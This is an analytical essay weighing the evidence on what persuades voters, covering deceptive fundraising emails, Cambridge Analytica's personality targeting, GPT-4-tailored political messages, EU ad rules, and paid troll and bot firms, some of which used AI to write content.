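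Two other objections have better answers. Rival campaigns cancelling each other out cannot explain the result, because opponents do not know who is in the treatment group. Voters being too saturated with messages to notice one more does not explain it either, because contact also failed in quiet races and succeeded in hard-fought primaries, and most people in the new studies had no other persuasive visit. The evidence on television and online advertising is thinner. It is compatible with the finding that television spots add a few hundredths of a point per hundred ads in a presidential race, so it is fairer to describe the effect as too small for these experiments to detect than as zero.

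Turnout work had a clearer effect. The same canvassers raised turnout in North Carolina by about 2 percentage points in 2016, and Kalla and Broockman estimate that they would have gained fewer votes by trying to persuade people instead. Canvassers had a list of who already supported the candidate, so most of the extra voters would be supporters. Campaigns & Elections' *Do Campaigns Still Have the Power of Persuasion?* noted that some consultants already preferred to spend on finding supporters and getting them to vote, as George W. Bush's campaign had done. Persuasion would still be worth more if campaigns could achieve large effects, since converting an opponent changes the margin by two votes rather than one.

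### Misleading emails and pre-ticked boxes

Testing did more obvious harm to donors than to voters, though critics of campaign technology mostly worried about manipulated votes. A misleading subject line or web form can raise more money than an honest one, and when it does, a campaign that measures only the money will choose it.

*Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (Mathur and colleagues, 2023) measures six ways of getting people to open a message, using more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and organisations in the 2020 election cycle. Three actively deceive the recipient, for example by filling in the sender's name so that the email looks like part of an existing conversation. The median active sender used these in 5 percent of its emails. The other three, such as sensational clickbait, exploit curiosity or create pressure, and the median active sender used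 them in 37 percent of its emails.

The word "manipulative" covers both minor and serious tactics here. The 37 percent figure consists of things like overexcited subject lines, which waste a few seconds. The 5 percent is more serious than it looks, because a campaign that writes every day will send everyone on its list one or two deceptive emails a month. Opening an email can also expose people to worse claims, such as false promises that someone will match their donation. Federal contribution limits prevent a rich supporter from legally matching thousands of gifts to a candidate. Mathur and colleagues collected emails at different places in the United States, which allowed them to show that senders were refining these tactics through A/B testing. They also found senders sharing email addresses in violation of their own privacy policies, and they argue that people with little digital experience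 suffer most.

In the costliest known case, Donald Trump's campaign used a pre-ticked box on its online donation form in 2020 to make gifts repeat every month. By September they repeated every week unless the donor noticed the box and cleared it. A second pre-ticked box added a one-off donation, and the campaign surrounded both boxes with bold text about other things. Shane Goldmacher reported in The New York Times in April 2021 that Trump's campaign, the Republican National Committee and their joint accounts made more than 530,000 online refunds, worth $64.3 million, in the last two and a half months of 2020. Joe Biden's campaign and the equivalent Democratic committees made 37,000, worth $5.6 million. Over the whole year, Trump's side refunded 10.7 percent of what it had raised through its online payment company, WinRed, compared with 2.2 percent for Biden's side through ActBlue.

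Refunds are an imperfect measure of the harm. Campaigns also return money for ordinary reasons, such as when a donor exceeds the legal limit, and some people who gave by mistake will never have noticed or asked for their money back. But routine refunds can't easily explain such a large difference between the two sides. Trump's campaign could also use the money before the election, when it needed it most, and repay much of it afterwards. Some Democratic committees used pre-ticked boxes too.

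### The 1991 Act and the exemptions for politics

Congress found in 1991 that more than 300,000 telephone solicitors were calling over 18 million Americans every day. Senator Ernest Hollings, who sponsored that year's Telephone Consumer Protection Act, described computerised calls as "the scourge of modern civilization". Under the Act, callers need a person's consent to play a recording on a home line, or to use a recording or an automatic dialler to call a mobile phone. People can sue for $500 per illegal call.

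The Act also let the FCC exempt non-commercial calls to homes, which it did in 1992. Campaigns could then play recorded messages to people at home without asking them first, although they still needed consent for mobile phones. The national Do Not Call registry, which opened in 2003, covers only sales calls. People had registered about 50 million numbers when it took effect that October, and campaigns could still call all of them. Congress also passed a law against unwanted email that year, but limited it to commercial messages.

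Politicians had an obvious interest in these exemptions, but they also had a constitutional argument for them, since American courts protect political speech more strongly than advertising. The Supreme Court tested part of that argument in 2020, after the consultants' trade association claimed that the ban on automated calls to mobile phones violated free speech. The Court struck down a recent exception for collectors of government-backed debts but left the ban in force, including for political calls. The exemption for home lines therefore looks more like a choice than a constitutional requirement. A year later the Court helped the list business by ruling that a machine counts as an automatic dialler only if it generates numbers randomly or in sequence, which excluded most software that calls or texts people from a stored list.

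Recorded calls had been common for about a decade when Congress passed the 1991 Act. Campaigns faced no limit on how often they could play recordings to a home line without consent until 2023, when a limit of three times in any 30 days came into force. The Act was more useful against AI voice calls, because its ban on "artificial" voices was broad enough for the FCC to apply it to them without a new law.

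Fundraising email has no comparable federal rule. In May 2021 the FEC's commissioners unanimously asked Congress to ban pre-ticked boxes for recurring donations. ActBlue told most of its users to stop using them that summer, but Congress had not passed a ban by the 2024 election.

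## Online microtargeting and Cambridge Analytica

Online advertising let campaigns use their lists to show a named voter one ad on Facebook and the neighbour a different one, instead of posting letters. Marketers call this *microtargeting*, which means choosing a message using data about the person who will see it. By 2018 many people believed that a British firm, Cambridge Analytica, had used it to swing elections by exploiting voters' personalities. The firm did obtain data on tens of millions of people, most of whom didn't know, but nobody has shown that its personality profiles changed many votes.

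Campaigns tried the new medium early but at first spent little on it. Facebook opened its self-service ad system in November 2007, and Barack Obama's campaign bought ads there the next year. According to The Influence Industry Project, his volunteers also collected information door to door, which analysts combined with commercial data to score how likely each person was to vote for him. Digital ads still made up only 2 to 3 percent of American political ad spending in 2016. By 2020 their share was 18 percent, or $1.6 billion, according to *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues. *Who Do Parties Target?* by Votta, Kruschinski and colleagues (2026) draws on Facebook and Instagram ads from 113 national elections in 95 countries between 2020 and 2022. The first major campaign therefore adopted the medium within about one year, but routine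 use took roughly a decade.

### From Likes to votes

Psychologists commonly describe personality by five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The theory behind Cambridge Analytica's pitch connected these traits to votes in four steps:

1. Estimate a person's traits from the pages they have "liked" on Facebook.
2. Find the same person in the voter files.
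3. Show them an ad written for people with those traits.
4. Win their vote, or keep an opponent's supporter at home.

Each step loses accuracy. Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel had shown that the first step was possible. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* explains that they compressed a table of 55,000 Likes into 100 underlying patterns and used these to predict users' characteristics. Later work, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, found that a model with 10 Likes judged someone's traits better than their coworkers did, and a model with 70 did better than their close friends. But coworkers are poor judges of personality, so a model can beat them and still make many mistakes.

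*Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues. It found that the correlation between people's digital traces and their personality traits ranged from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. At 0.40, the traces account for 16 percent of the variation in extraversion (0.40²). Assuming that predicted and actual scores both follow a bell curve, a firm that used the traces to split people into a more extraverted half and a less extraverted half would put about 63 percent in the correct half, compared with 50 percent by chance.

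Mistakes in sorting people remove most of the benefit of matching ads to personality. Suppose a firm has two ads, each designed for a different personality type, and each ad persuades 1.2 percent of the people it suits and 0.8 percent of the rest. If the firm sorts 63 percent of people correctly, its ads will persuade 0.63 × 1.2 + 0.37 × 0.8 = 1.05 percent of them. Showing the two ads at random would persuade 1.00 percent. Matching people to voter files adds errors, because some people are missing and others get the wrong profile. Changing how people vote is the hardest step, since even conversations on the doorstep have had about zero average effect on vote choice late in a general election.

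### What Cambridge Analytica obtained and sold

Cambridge Analytica was the main brand name of the SCL group, directed by Alexander Nix. Its Facebook data came from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic who had built a personality quiz app called thisisyourdigitallife. About 300,000 people used the app. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data on users' friends unless the friends had restricted this in their settings. Facebook later estimated that the app had collected data on up to 87 million people.

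Facebook tightened its rules in April 2014 and refused Kogan's request to keep his access for research, but it let the app keep running during a grace period. In June his company signed a contract to supply data to SCL, which eventually received it for about 30 million registered American voters. SCL matched these people to its own files by name, date of birth and location. Each resulting record combined a person's name, address and age with predicted personality traits, party leaning and voting habits.

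The fullest account of what happened next comes from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, which reviewed 31 servers, 42 computers and 700 terabytes of data. Its final letter to Parliament, ICO (2020), describes a much more ordinary firm than the one SCL advertised. SCL's brochures claimed more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the regulator thought was probably an exaggeration. The largest dataset listed in the letter had 3,000 data points on 100 million people, and the personality data had about 10 data points on 30 million. Much of the rest was voter and consumer data that anyone could buy from companies such as Acxiom and Experian.

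SCL's methods were ordinary too. Its analysts downloaded free software libraries and tried standard models to see which predicted best. The models had some success with people whose data was used to build them, but the ICO thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Internal messages showed that some employees doubted the predictions and worried about what their bosses were telling the public.

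Some of SCL's work for clients had little to do with psychology. For the 2014 midterm elections, it paid a Canadian firm, AggregateIQ, to build Ripon, a tool that helped campaigns organise doorstep visits, phone calls and emails. AggregateIQ also placed Facebook ads for SCL's clients. SCL then worked in the 2016 Republican primaries, most prominently for Senator Ted Cruz, and later for Donald Trump's campaign. The ICO found signs that SCL had used similar personality models with the Republican National Committee's data, but could not determine whether any particular campaign had used Kogan's data. It also found that SCL had no part in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union beyond some early work on the membership data of UKIP, a party that campaigned to leave. The data Kogan gave SCL covered American voters, so it could not have helped in the referendum.

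The regulator's evidence had gaps. Several senior figures refused interviews, and some devices were encrypted or damaged. A former member of the parliamentary committee that had investigated the affair complained in Byline Times (2020) that the letter was narrow. It did not address a Channel 4 News report that Trump's campaign had tried to deter African Americans from voting. The US Senate's intelligence committee never saw the firm's internal communications, according to evidence given to the UK Parliament. The letter is therefore much better evidence of what SCL owned than of everything it did for its clients.

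### Ads matched to personality

In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) used Facebook Likes to target ads by personality, which Facebook did not let advertisers do directly. From a database of people who had taken a personality test, they picked Likes associated with especially high or low scores on a trait. Liking "Stargate" or "Computers", for example, indicated introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" indicated extraversion. In their largest campaign, a British beauty retailer's ads reached 3.1 million women. Some women saw an ad written for their own personality type, and others saw one written for the opposite type.

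About 15 of every 100,000 women bought something after a matching ad, compared with 10 after a mismatched one. That 54 percent rise is based on only 390 purchases, and matching made no difference to clicks. In a campaign for a crossword app, matched ads brought 31 percent more installations, but the effect was clear only among people low in openness. In a third campaign, for a puzzle game, a gentler text written for introverts brought 15 percent more installations than the company's usual text. That comparison used a single audience, so part of the gain may have come from the new text being better overall.

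In 2018 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson, who study online experiments, objected that Facebook had not assigned the ads at random. Its delivery system shows each ad to the people it predicts will respond. Within the extraverted audience, the people shown the extraverted ad may already have been more likely to buy than those shown the introverted ad. Purchases would then differ even if personality had no effect.

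Pal and Susarla (2026), in *Algorithm or Creative?*, devised a way to measure how much delivery matters. They ran a campaign on Facebook's parent company, Meta, with three versions of an ad:

- an ordinary ad;
- the same visible ad, with a phrase aimed at women included only in the information that the delivery system reads;
- an ad in which users could see the phrase too.

The hidden phrase alone raised women's share of the audience by 2.07 percentage points, and making it visible lowered their share by 0.68 points. A normal test would have shown only the net change of 1.39 points, and the advertiser would have credited it to the wording. This experiment did not measure purchases, and a shift of two points is too small to explain a 54 percent rise in sales. But the experiment does show that a few words can change who sees an ad, which is the flaw Eckles and his co-authors had identified.

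The size of the result is another reason for caution. The puzzle game's audience, which Matz and colleagues call highly introverted, had an average extraversion score of −0.25. If that is in standard deviations, as is usual, only about 60 percent of its members were more introverted than the average person. The beauty campaign may have done better, but even if it sorted 70 percent of women correctly, an ad that really suited a woman would have to work three times as well as one that didn't for matched ads to sell one and a half times as much as mismatched ones: (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1) = 1.5. A change of wording and picture could conceivably do that, but a smaller effect combined with uneven delivery seems more likely. Matz and colleagues instead regard their figures as a conservative estimate of what full profiles could achieve, because they used only one Like per person.

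### One good message or many

Instead of tailoring ads to different people, a campaign can test many ads and show everyone the one that works best overall. MIT News' *Study* describes a 2023 paper in which Ben Tappin and four colleagues compared the two approaches. They showed video ads about an immigration bill or a universal basic income to more than 23,000 people and recorded which ads persuaded which kinds of people. They used the results to train a model to match ads to people. Then they randomly assigned another 5,000 people to see the model's choice, the ad that had worked best overall, a random ad or no ad.

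Choosing ads by one attribute, such as party, had up to 70 percent more effect on support for a policy than showing everyone the single best ad, though both effects were small. Using more attributes, up to four, added nothing. The advantage varied a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign. David Rand, one of the researchers, thought campaigns would often benefit from targeting, but said it was "clearly not mind control".

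Rand also told MIT News that campaigns would struggle to copy the method because they get little reliable feedback on votes. The experiment trained its model on 23,000 people's answers about two policies. Few campaigns have comparable data on their own messages, and their opponents and issues may change before they can use it.

Language models remove some of the labor of microtargeting, because they can write a separate message for every voter. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested whether tailoring makes these messages more persuasive. They asked 8,587 Americans for details such as age, religion, occupation and party, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write arguments of about 200 words on one of four issues. Some participants read an argument tailored to between one and nine of their own attributes, and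 others read one tailored to attributes they did not have. A third group read an untailored argument, and a control group read nothing. The table shows the increase in support over the control group, in percentage points.

| Issue | Tailored correctly | Tailored to wrong attributes | Not tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
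| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

On average, tailoring did not help, and the untailored argument did significantly better on China and NATO. Tailoring to more attributes made no clear difference. Arguments tailored to the wrong attributes had only half the effect of untailored ones, which is a serious problem for a firm that has to guess people's traits from their Likes. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4's tailoring may have relied on inaccurate or stereotyped assumptions about what different groups believe. They tested a 2023 model with one set of instructions and expect later models to tailor better. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* also found that AI-customised messages changed attitudes no more than one generic message.

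Some studies do find an advantage. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, AI-written political ads that fitted people's personalities persuaded an estimated 2,490 more people in every 100,000. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people one standard deviation more extraverted were willing to pay $33 more for an iPhone after reading an ad written for extraverts. But the political estimate comes from people's ratings of how persuasive an ad was, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts measured support for the policy itself. People may well prefer an ad that fits their personality without changing their minds about the policy.

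### Removing political ads before the 2020 election

Experiments on single ads can miss the combined effect of a long campaign. Allcott and colleagues therefore studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users who had volunteered. For the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, they removed all political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers and left the ads in the others' feeds. Meta took part in the study but could not block its publication.

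Removing the ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, donations, turnout or opinions of the candidates. The results rule out effects on turnout larger than about 0.7 percentage points. (The article gives this limit as 0.0069 percentage points, but it evidently counts turnout as 0 or 1, which makes it 0.69 points.) On the same reading, the data are compatible with a change of up to 2.7 points in Trump's margin over Joe Biden among these volunteers. That excludes the large shifts that critics of microtargeting feared, but a smaller shift could still matter in a close state.

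Campaigns used microtargeting mainly to reach supporters, as they had used postal and email lists before it. In the same study, the average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political ads a week, mostly from their own side. Of the presidential ads, 46 percent were fundraising appeals and only 26 percent were meant to persuade. Undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had already made up their minds.

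Allcott and colleagues separately removed only the ads that campaigns had targeted with their own data, such as lists of voters or website visitors. These made up 62 percent of all political ads in the control group. Trump's vote rose slightly among users who no longer saw them, but the change was not significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. Removing every political ad had no such effect, so chance is the best explanation.

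Ads with tiny effects can still be worth buying if they are cheap. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers calculate that $1,000 of extra spending brought a party at most 30 net votes and $2,208 in donations. They compare this with an estimated 6 votes per $1,000 for television, but the 30 votes are an upper limit and the true number could be zero.

The main evidence on the other side concerns ads meant to keep people from voting. In *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) recruited about 13,500 Americans to install software that recorded the ads they saw before the 2016 election, then checked official records to see who had voted. Non-white people in battleground states, especially in counties where minorities formed the majority, saw the most suppression ads. Turnout was 1.86 percentage points lower among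 people who had seen such ads than among similar people who had not.

Kim and colleagues adjusted for 35 characteristics, but the ads were not randomly assigned. Advertisers and Facebook's delivery system may have used information the researchers lacked to target people who were already less likely to vote. The suppression category was also broad, covering both promotion of third-party candidates and false information about voting. For these reasons, the estimate may be too high. But the null result from 2020 does not show that suppression ads are harmless, because an average over tens of thousands of volunteers could easily miss harm to a small group.

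### Why advertisers rarely find out what works

Even businesses, which can count their sales, struggle to measure what online ads achieve. In 2012 the auction site eBay stopped paying for ads that appeared when people searched for its name on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engines. Almost everyone who would have clicked on the ads clicked on the free link instead. The economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis then had eBay switch off its Google ads for other searches in about 30 percent of the United States for two months. Sales barely changed. They estimated that eBay lost 63 cents of every dollar it spent on these ads. A simple correlation between spending and sales had suggested a return of more than 4,000 percent.

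The correlation was so misleading because search ads reach people who are already looking for something to buy. Only new and occasional customers bought more because of the ads. Better targeting can make this problem worse, because a system that gets very good at finding likely buyers will show them more ads, and advertisers will credit those ads with more sales that would have happened anyway. A political campaign has the same problem when it shows donation ads to its keenest supporters.

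Even random assignment may not give a useful answer. Purchases varied too much for a clear result in the Yahoo experiment, and Randall Lewis and Justin Rao found the same problem in 25 large online advertising experiments that they analysed in a 2015 paper. Suppose that a campaign costs 14 cents per customer, that a retailer keeps half of any extra sales, and that customers spend $7 on average with a standard deviation of $75. These figures are close to an example that Lewis and Rao give. To earn a 25 percent return, the ads must raise sales by 35 cents per customer:

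(0.5 × $0.35 − $0.14) / $0.14 = 0.25

With a million customers each in the treatment and control groups, the margin of error on the sales difference is about 21 cents either way, so the estimated return would range from a loss of 49 percent to a gain of 99 percent. A vendor and a sceptic could honestly disagree about whether the campaign was worth the money.

### Mind control and control over data

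One fear about Cambridge Analytica was that a firm with a profile of someone's personality could control how that person voted. Christopher Wylie, the former employee who revealed the firm's use of Facebook data, described its work as psychological warfare. Experiments with messages matched to people's personalities give little support to this fear.

The other fear was that people had lost control of information about themselves, and the public debate probably understated this problem. Someone could end up in SCL's files because a friend had taken a quiz. Investigators found the data in personal Gmail accounts and on various servers, with little sign of proper security. In April 2017 Nix certified to Facebook that SCL had deleted the data, but employees were unsure how well the deletion had worked. This loss of control was harmful even if no votes changed. The problem also extends well beyond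 SCL, because the other data in its files came mostly from brokers who sold it openly.

Regulators punished Facebook for losing control of users' data. The ICO fined it £500,000, which was the maximum under the law at the time, according to the law firm Wiggin. In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, imposed a $5 billion penalty, by far its largest for a breach of privacy. Facebook had promised in a 2012 settlement not to mislead users about who could see their information, and the commission found that the company had broken this promise, partly by giving apps data about users' friends. The penalty equalled a little over a month of Facebook's 2018 revenue. Two of the five commissioners voted against the 2019 settlement because they thought it left the company's business model intact.

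### Limits by the platforms and by the European Union

The platforms restricted political targeting before most lawmakers did. Twitter banned political ads in November 2019 but began allowing them again in 2023 under a new owner. From January 2020, Google let election advertisers choose audiences only by age, gender, location down to the postcode, and the subject of the page where the ad appeared. Facebook opened a public library of political ads in 2018 and in 2022 removed options for targeting people by interests related to politics, religion or health. It still let campaigns upload their own lists of voters, the method used to target most political ads in Allcott and colleagues' study.

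In March 2024, the EU adopted Regulation 2024/900, the first broad law aimed at political microtargeting. Most of it took effect on 10 October 2025. Every political ad must carry a label that identifies its sponsor and the election or law it concerns, and must show where to find details of its cost and targeting. Online advertisers may target political ads only with personal data that people provided themselves and explicitly agreed to have used for that purpose. The regulation forbids profiling based on sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion or political opinions. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to 6 percent of their annual worldwide turnover.

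Regulation was adopted about sixteen years after Obama's 2008 campaign, and the main rules began to apply about a year later. The regulatory lag is still growing in the United States, where no federal law restricts how campaigns target online ads.

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads in the EU rather than comply with a law meant to make them more transparent, and Meta followed in July 2025. Google complained that the law defined political ads too broadly and that the company had no reliable data on local elections. Meta called the requirements unworkable. Both withdrew by early October 2025, which ended most political ads on the largest platforms. Meta also stopped ads on social issues, which affected charities as well as parties. Campaigns could still post without paying, hire influencers or buy ads elsewhere, and researchers who monitored the Dutch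 election that October found party ads that Meta had failed to block.

The withdrawal probably changed few votes, judging by the 2020 experiment. It may matter more to new parties and small charities, which have few followers to read their unpaid posts. Where political ads continue, the labels may do little to weaken their effect. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies of ads tailored to personality. Some people saw a pop-up warning about the targeting, but the tailored ads kept their persuasive advantage.

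## Paid trolls, bots and disinformation firms

Rules on political ads do not reach people who hide that they are campaigning. To pass as ordinary users, they use *trolls* (people paid to run accounts under invented identities) and *bots* (accounts run by software). Some governments run these operations themselves, and others hire firms. The operations can produce large numbers of accounts, posts and followers, but the few studies that link fake accounts to real voters have found no measurable change in opinions or votes.

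### How a client buys a campaign

In 2022 reporters from Radio France, TheMarker and Haaretz posed as agents of an African leader who wanted to delay an election. *Team Jorge* (Andrzejewski, 2023) describes how a series of intermediaries, including former intelligence officers, led them to an Israeli consultant who called himself Jorge and quoted about €6 million for the job. The reporters later identified him as Tal Hanan, who denied any wrongdoing. Alexander Nix of Cambridge Analytica had dealt with Hanan in 2015 without knowing his surname, and had received a brochure that priced eight weeks of preparatory research at $160,000, plus $40,000 for travel.

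Hanan's main product was software called AIMS, which controlled more than 30,000 fake people with accounts on Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and other services. An associate said one operator could handle 300 of them, so about a hundred operators could run them all. The software also wrote posts. When Hanan typed in a few keywords about Chad's president, it produced ten tweets attacking the government in 12 seconds. To test how well AIMS could spread a story, the reporters asked for a false rumour that an internet-famous emu had died. They then used the accounts that posted the rumour to trace about 20 other campaigns.

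Hanan also claimed that he could place stories on French television, and showed the reporters a clip of a BFM TV presenter reading an item about yacht builders in Monaco. The lobbyist who had supplied the item said that such orders pass through several intermediaries who do not know the final client. This protects the client from exposure but also makes it hard for them to check what they paid for.

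Sellers therefore report numbers, such as Hanan's boast that he worked on 33 presidential campaigns and won 27. Nobody has verified this, and it would prove little if true, since a firm that worked only for candidates with an 80 percent chance of winning could expect about 26 victories without influencing any votes. Operators also count followers, likes and page views. ABC News' *Russian-linked cybercampaigns put bull's-eye on France's Olympics and elections* describes measuring tools embedded in a campaign website, probably to convince "whoever is doing the payouts" that the money was well spent.

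*Industrialized Disinformation* (Bradshaw, Bailey and Howard, 2021) reports that Archimedes Group, another Israeli firm, ran campaigns in Africa, Latin America and South East Asia. In May 2019 Facebook banned the firm and removed 265 of its accounts, pages, groups and events. About 2.8 million accounts followed at least one of the pages, and the network had spent roughly $812,000 on Facebook ads. The follower count does not show how many followers were real, saw the posts or believed them.

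Russia's Internet Research Agency did most of this work in-house. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a St Petersburg businessman with close ties to the Kremlin, financed it. According to an American indictment of 2018, the agency employed hundreds of people, with separate departments for graphics, data analysis and search engines, and by July 2016 more than 80 of them worked on the United States. They posed as American activists, bought ads and organised rallies. The wider project, which also targeted Russians and people in other countries, had a monthly budget of more than $1.25 million in September 2016. Staff also tracked audience size, likes, comments and reposts.

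### What the Oxford counts measure

Each year from 2017 to 2020, the Oxford Internet Institute published a list of countries where governments or parties organised manipulation on social media. *The Global Disinformation Order* (2019) gives the totals for the first three years. Bradshaw and colleagues give the 2020 total and the number of countries where private firms did this work.

| Year of inventory | Countries with organised manipulation | Countries with private firms involved |
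|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 28 | 9 |
| 2018 | 48 | 21 |
| 2019 | 70 | 25 |
| 2020 | 81 | 48 |

Bradshaw and colleagues also found more than 65 firms selling these services since 2018, and counted almost $60 million in contracts since 2009. If the first contracts date from 2009, the industry began using fake accounts about three years after Twitter launched and Facebook opened to the general public. By 2020, parties or politicians in 61 countries had used such methods.

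A country entered the inventory only after someone had exposed an operation there. The researchers searched news articles for words such as "bot" and "troll", then added published research, wrote case studies and asked experts to check them. After the 2016 American election, many more journalists looked for fake accounts, and Facebook and Twitter began to announce what they had removed. If 100 countries had run such operations every year, and investigators had exposed 28 percent of them in 2017 and 81 percent in 2020, the totals would match the table even though the number of countries had not grown. The 2020 inventory also counted state-funded media as government agencies for the first time. Some of the growth is probably real, because social media spread and the trade was profitable, but these counts don't measure how much.

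The spending total is even less reliable because it includes only confirmed contracts. Hanan's asking price for one job was about a tenth of that total, so either most of the money remains hidden or sellers ask for much more than they usually get, and probably both.

Government counts have the same problem. Viginum, the French government's service for detecting foreign interference online, had documented 259 cases of manipulation by April 2026, 174 of them linked to foreign interference, according to the Haut-commissariat à la stratégie et au plan's *Contre les ingérences, pour un nouveau bouclier démocratique, français et européen* (2026). The count starts in 2021 because France created Viginum that year.

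### Who saw the Russian accounts in 2016

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,496 American Twitter users who had agreed to share their account names. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them about politics in April 2016 and just before the election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these users followed and picked out the posts that Twitter had traced to foreign influence campaigns.

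They estimated that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one post from the Russian accounts in the eight months before the election. But 1 percent of the sample, about 15 people, accounted for 70 percent of exposures, and 10 percent accounted for 98 percent. Strong Republicans, who needed the least persuading to vote for Donald Trump, received about nine times as many of these posts as Democrats or independents. Most people saw them by accident, when an ordinary user they followed reposted one. In the month before the election, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

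Exposure had no measurable relationship with changes in people's views on eight policy issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in how they voted. The results for attitudes exclude only fairly large effects. Eady and colleagues could rule out a change of more than 0.2 standard deviations for all but one outcome, but they cite a large experiment in which television ads about policy issues changed opinions by about 0.01 standard deviations.

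The limit on votes is tighter. The central estimate was that exposure cost Trump 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from −1.15 to 0.78. Take the end most favourable to him, and suppose that 0.78 percent of Twitter users switched from Hillary Clinton to Trump. About 21 percent of American adults used Twitter, so if they voted at the same rate as everyone else and lived evenly across the states, the effect on his margin would be:

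0.78 × 0.21 × 2 = 0.33 percentage points

Trump won Michigan by 0.2 points and Wisconsin by 0.77. The data therefore do not quite rule out an effect large enough to decide Michigan, but Clinton also needed states she lost by more. The most likely effect is close to zero.

The study was observational, and people's feeds depend on whom they choose to follow. Comparing each person's answers over time controls for fixed differences between people, but not for everything else that happened to them during the campaign. The researchers also could not tell which posts people read. They studied only Twitter, while Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian content over two years.

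Christopher Bail and colleagues (2020) had already studied 1,239 Twitter users in late 2017, comparing those who interacted with the agency's accounts with those who did not. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* recounts that they found no substantial effect on six political attitudes and behaviours. They suggested that the accounts mostly reached people who were already polarised. Their study is the weaker test of what happened in 2016 because its data covered a single month a year after the election, when Twitter had already removed many of the accounts. A working paper found that users changed how often they tweeted, and their tone, after the agency's bots contacted them, but its evidence was only correlational.

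### Harassment, news coverage and distrust

Average opinion is a poor measure of the harm done by an operation that targets one person. Before the French municipal elections of March 2026, a fake blog accused Sébastien Delogu, a left-wing candidate for mayor of Marseille, of rape. Posters around the city carried codes that led to the blog. A fake Facebook page in the name of a real child protection charity targeted François Piquemal, the left's candidate in Toulouse. Viginum classed the claims as plainly inaccurate or misleading and found that the campaign had reached few people.

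Piquemal narrowly lost his run-off and asked a court to annul the result, while a third target, David Guiraud, won in Roubaix. According to Reuters' *France probes whether Israeli firm BlackCore interfered in local elections, sources say* (2026), Delogu withdrew before the second round to avoid splitting the left-wing vote. None of this shows that the smears changed a result. But a rape accusation can hurt a candidate and his family without changing any votes, and the threat of being accused may keep other people out of politics.

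Surveys of people who saw fake accounts can also miss effects on people reached through other media. The item on BFM TV reached viewers who had never seen one of Hanan's avatars. The null result for Russia's Twitter accounts also does not apply to the Democratic emails that Russian military intelligence stole and leaked in 2016, which newspapers covered for weeks.

Distrust is harder to measure because people can lose faith in an election without seeing any of the posts. Eady and colleagues suggest that Russia's campaign may have had its greatest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. That is plausible, but they did not test it. If they are right, exaggerated reports of foreign influence help the operators by spreading distrust.

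### More posts from AI, but few more readers

Covert operators adopted AI quickly. Hanan demonstrated his automatic tweets in 2022, and the Israeli firm Stoic was using AI to write comments within about a year of ChatGPT's release that November. Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had allocated about $2 million for Stoic's campaign, which used hundreds of fake accounts to send pro-Israel comments to members of the US Congress. Arab News reports that the Israeli watchdog FakeReporter found no "widespread impact". CyberScoop describes near-identical wording in many of the network's posts, which suggests that AI-written text had not made the accounts convincing.

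Citizen Lab (2025), a research group at the University of Toronto, exposed a network on X that used AI-made material to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government. The group concluded that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor under close supervision, was probably responsible. Few users engaged with the posts of their own accord, though some posts received tens of thousands of views after the operators shared them with large communities on X and possibly paid to promote them.

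The French smear campaign shows how little a large supply of fake material can achieve. Its operators used Google's Gemini to make images and built at least four websites in ten days. On the day the fake Marseille blog's Facebook page published its first post, 500 Facebook pages liked it, many of which had no followers and were labelled as beauty pages. The page impersonating the charity had 1,900 followers, which also appeared to be fake. These figures would look respectable in a report to a client, but almost nobody saw the campaign. The operators also misspelled Delogu's name in the addresses of several accounts and apparently uploaded a picture of their computer desktop by mistake.

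OpenAI found a similar mismatch in two Chinese operations that had used ChatGPT. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) attributes one to people who probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. They used ChatGPT to write comments, make cartoons, produce code for logging in to many accounts, and polish work reports describing their methods. Most of the posts received little or no engagement. OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts.

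OpenAI had an interest in the case, because it depends on data centres and some of the accounts had attacked it directly. Its evidence that the accounts were fake does not show that the complaint about electricity prices was wrong. But OpenAI also reported that almost nobody responded, which a company trying to exaggerate the threat would be unlikely to do.

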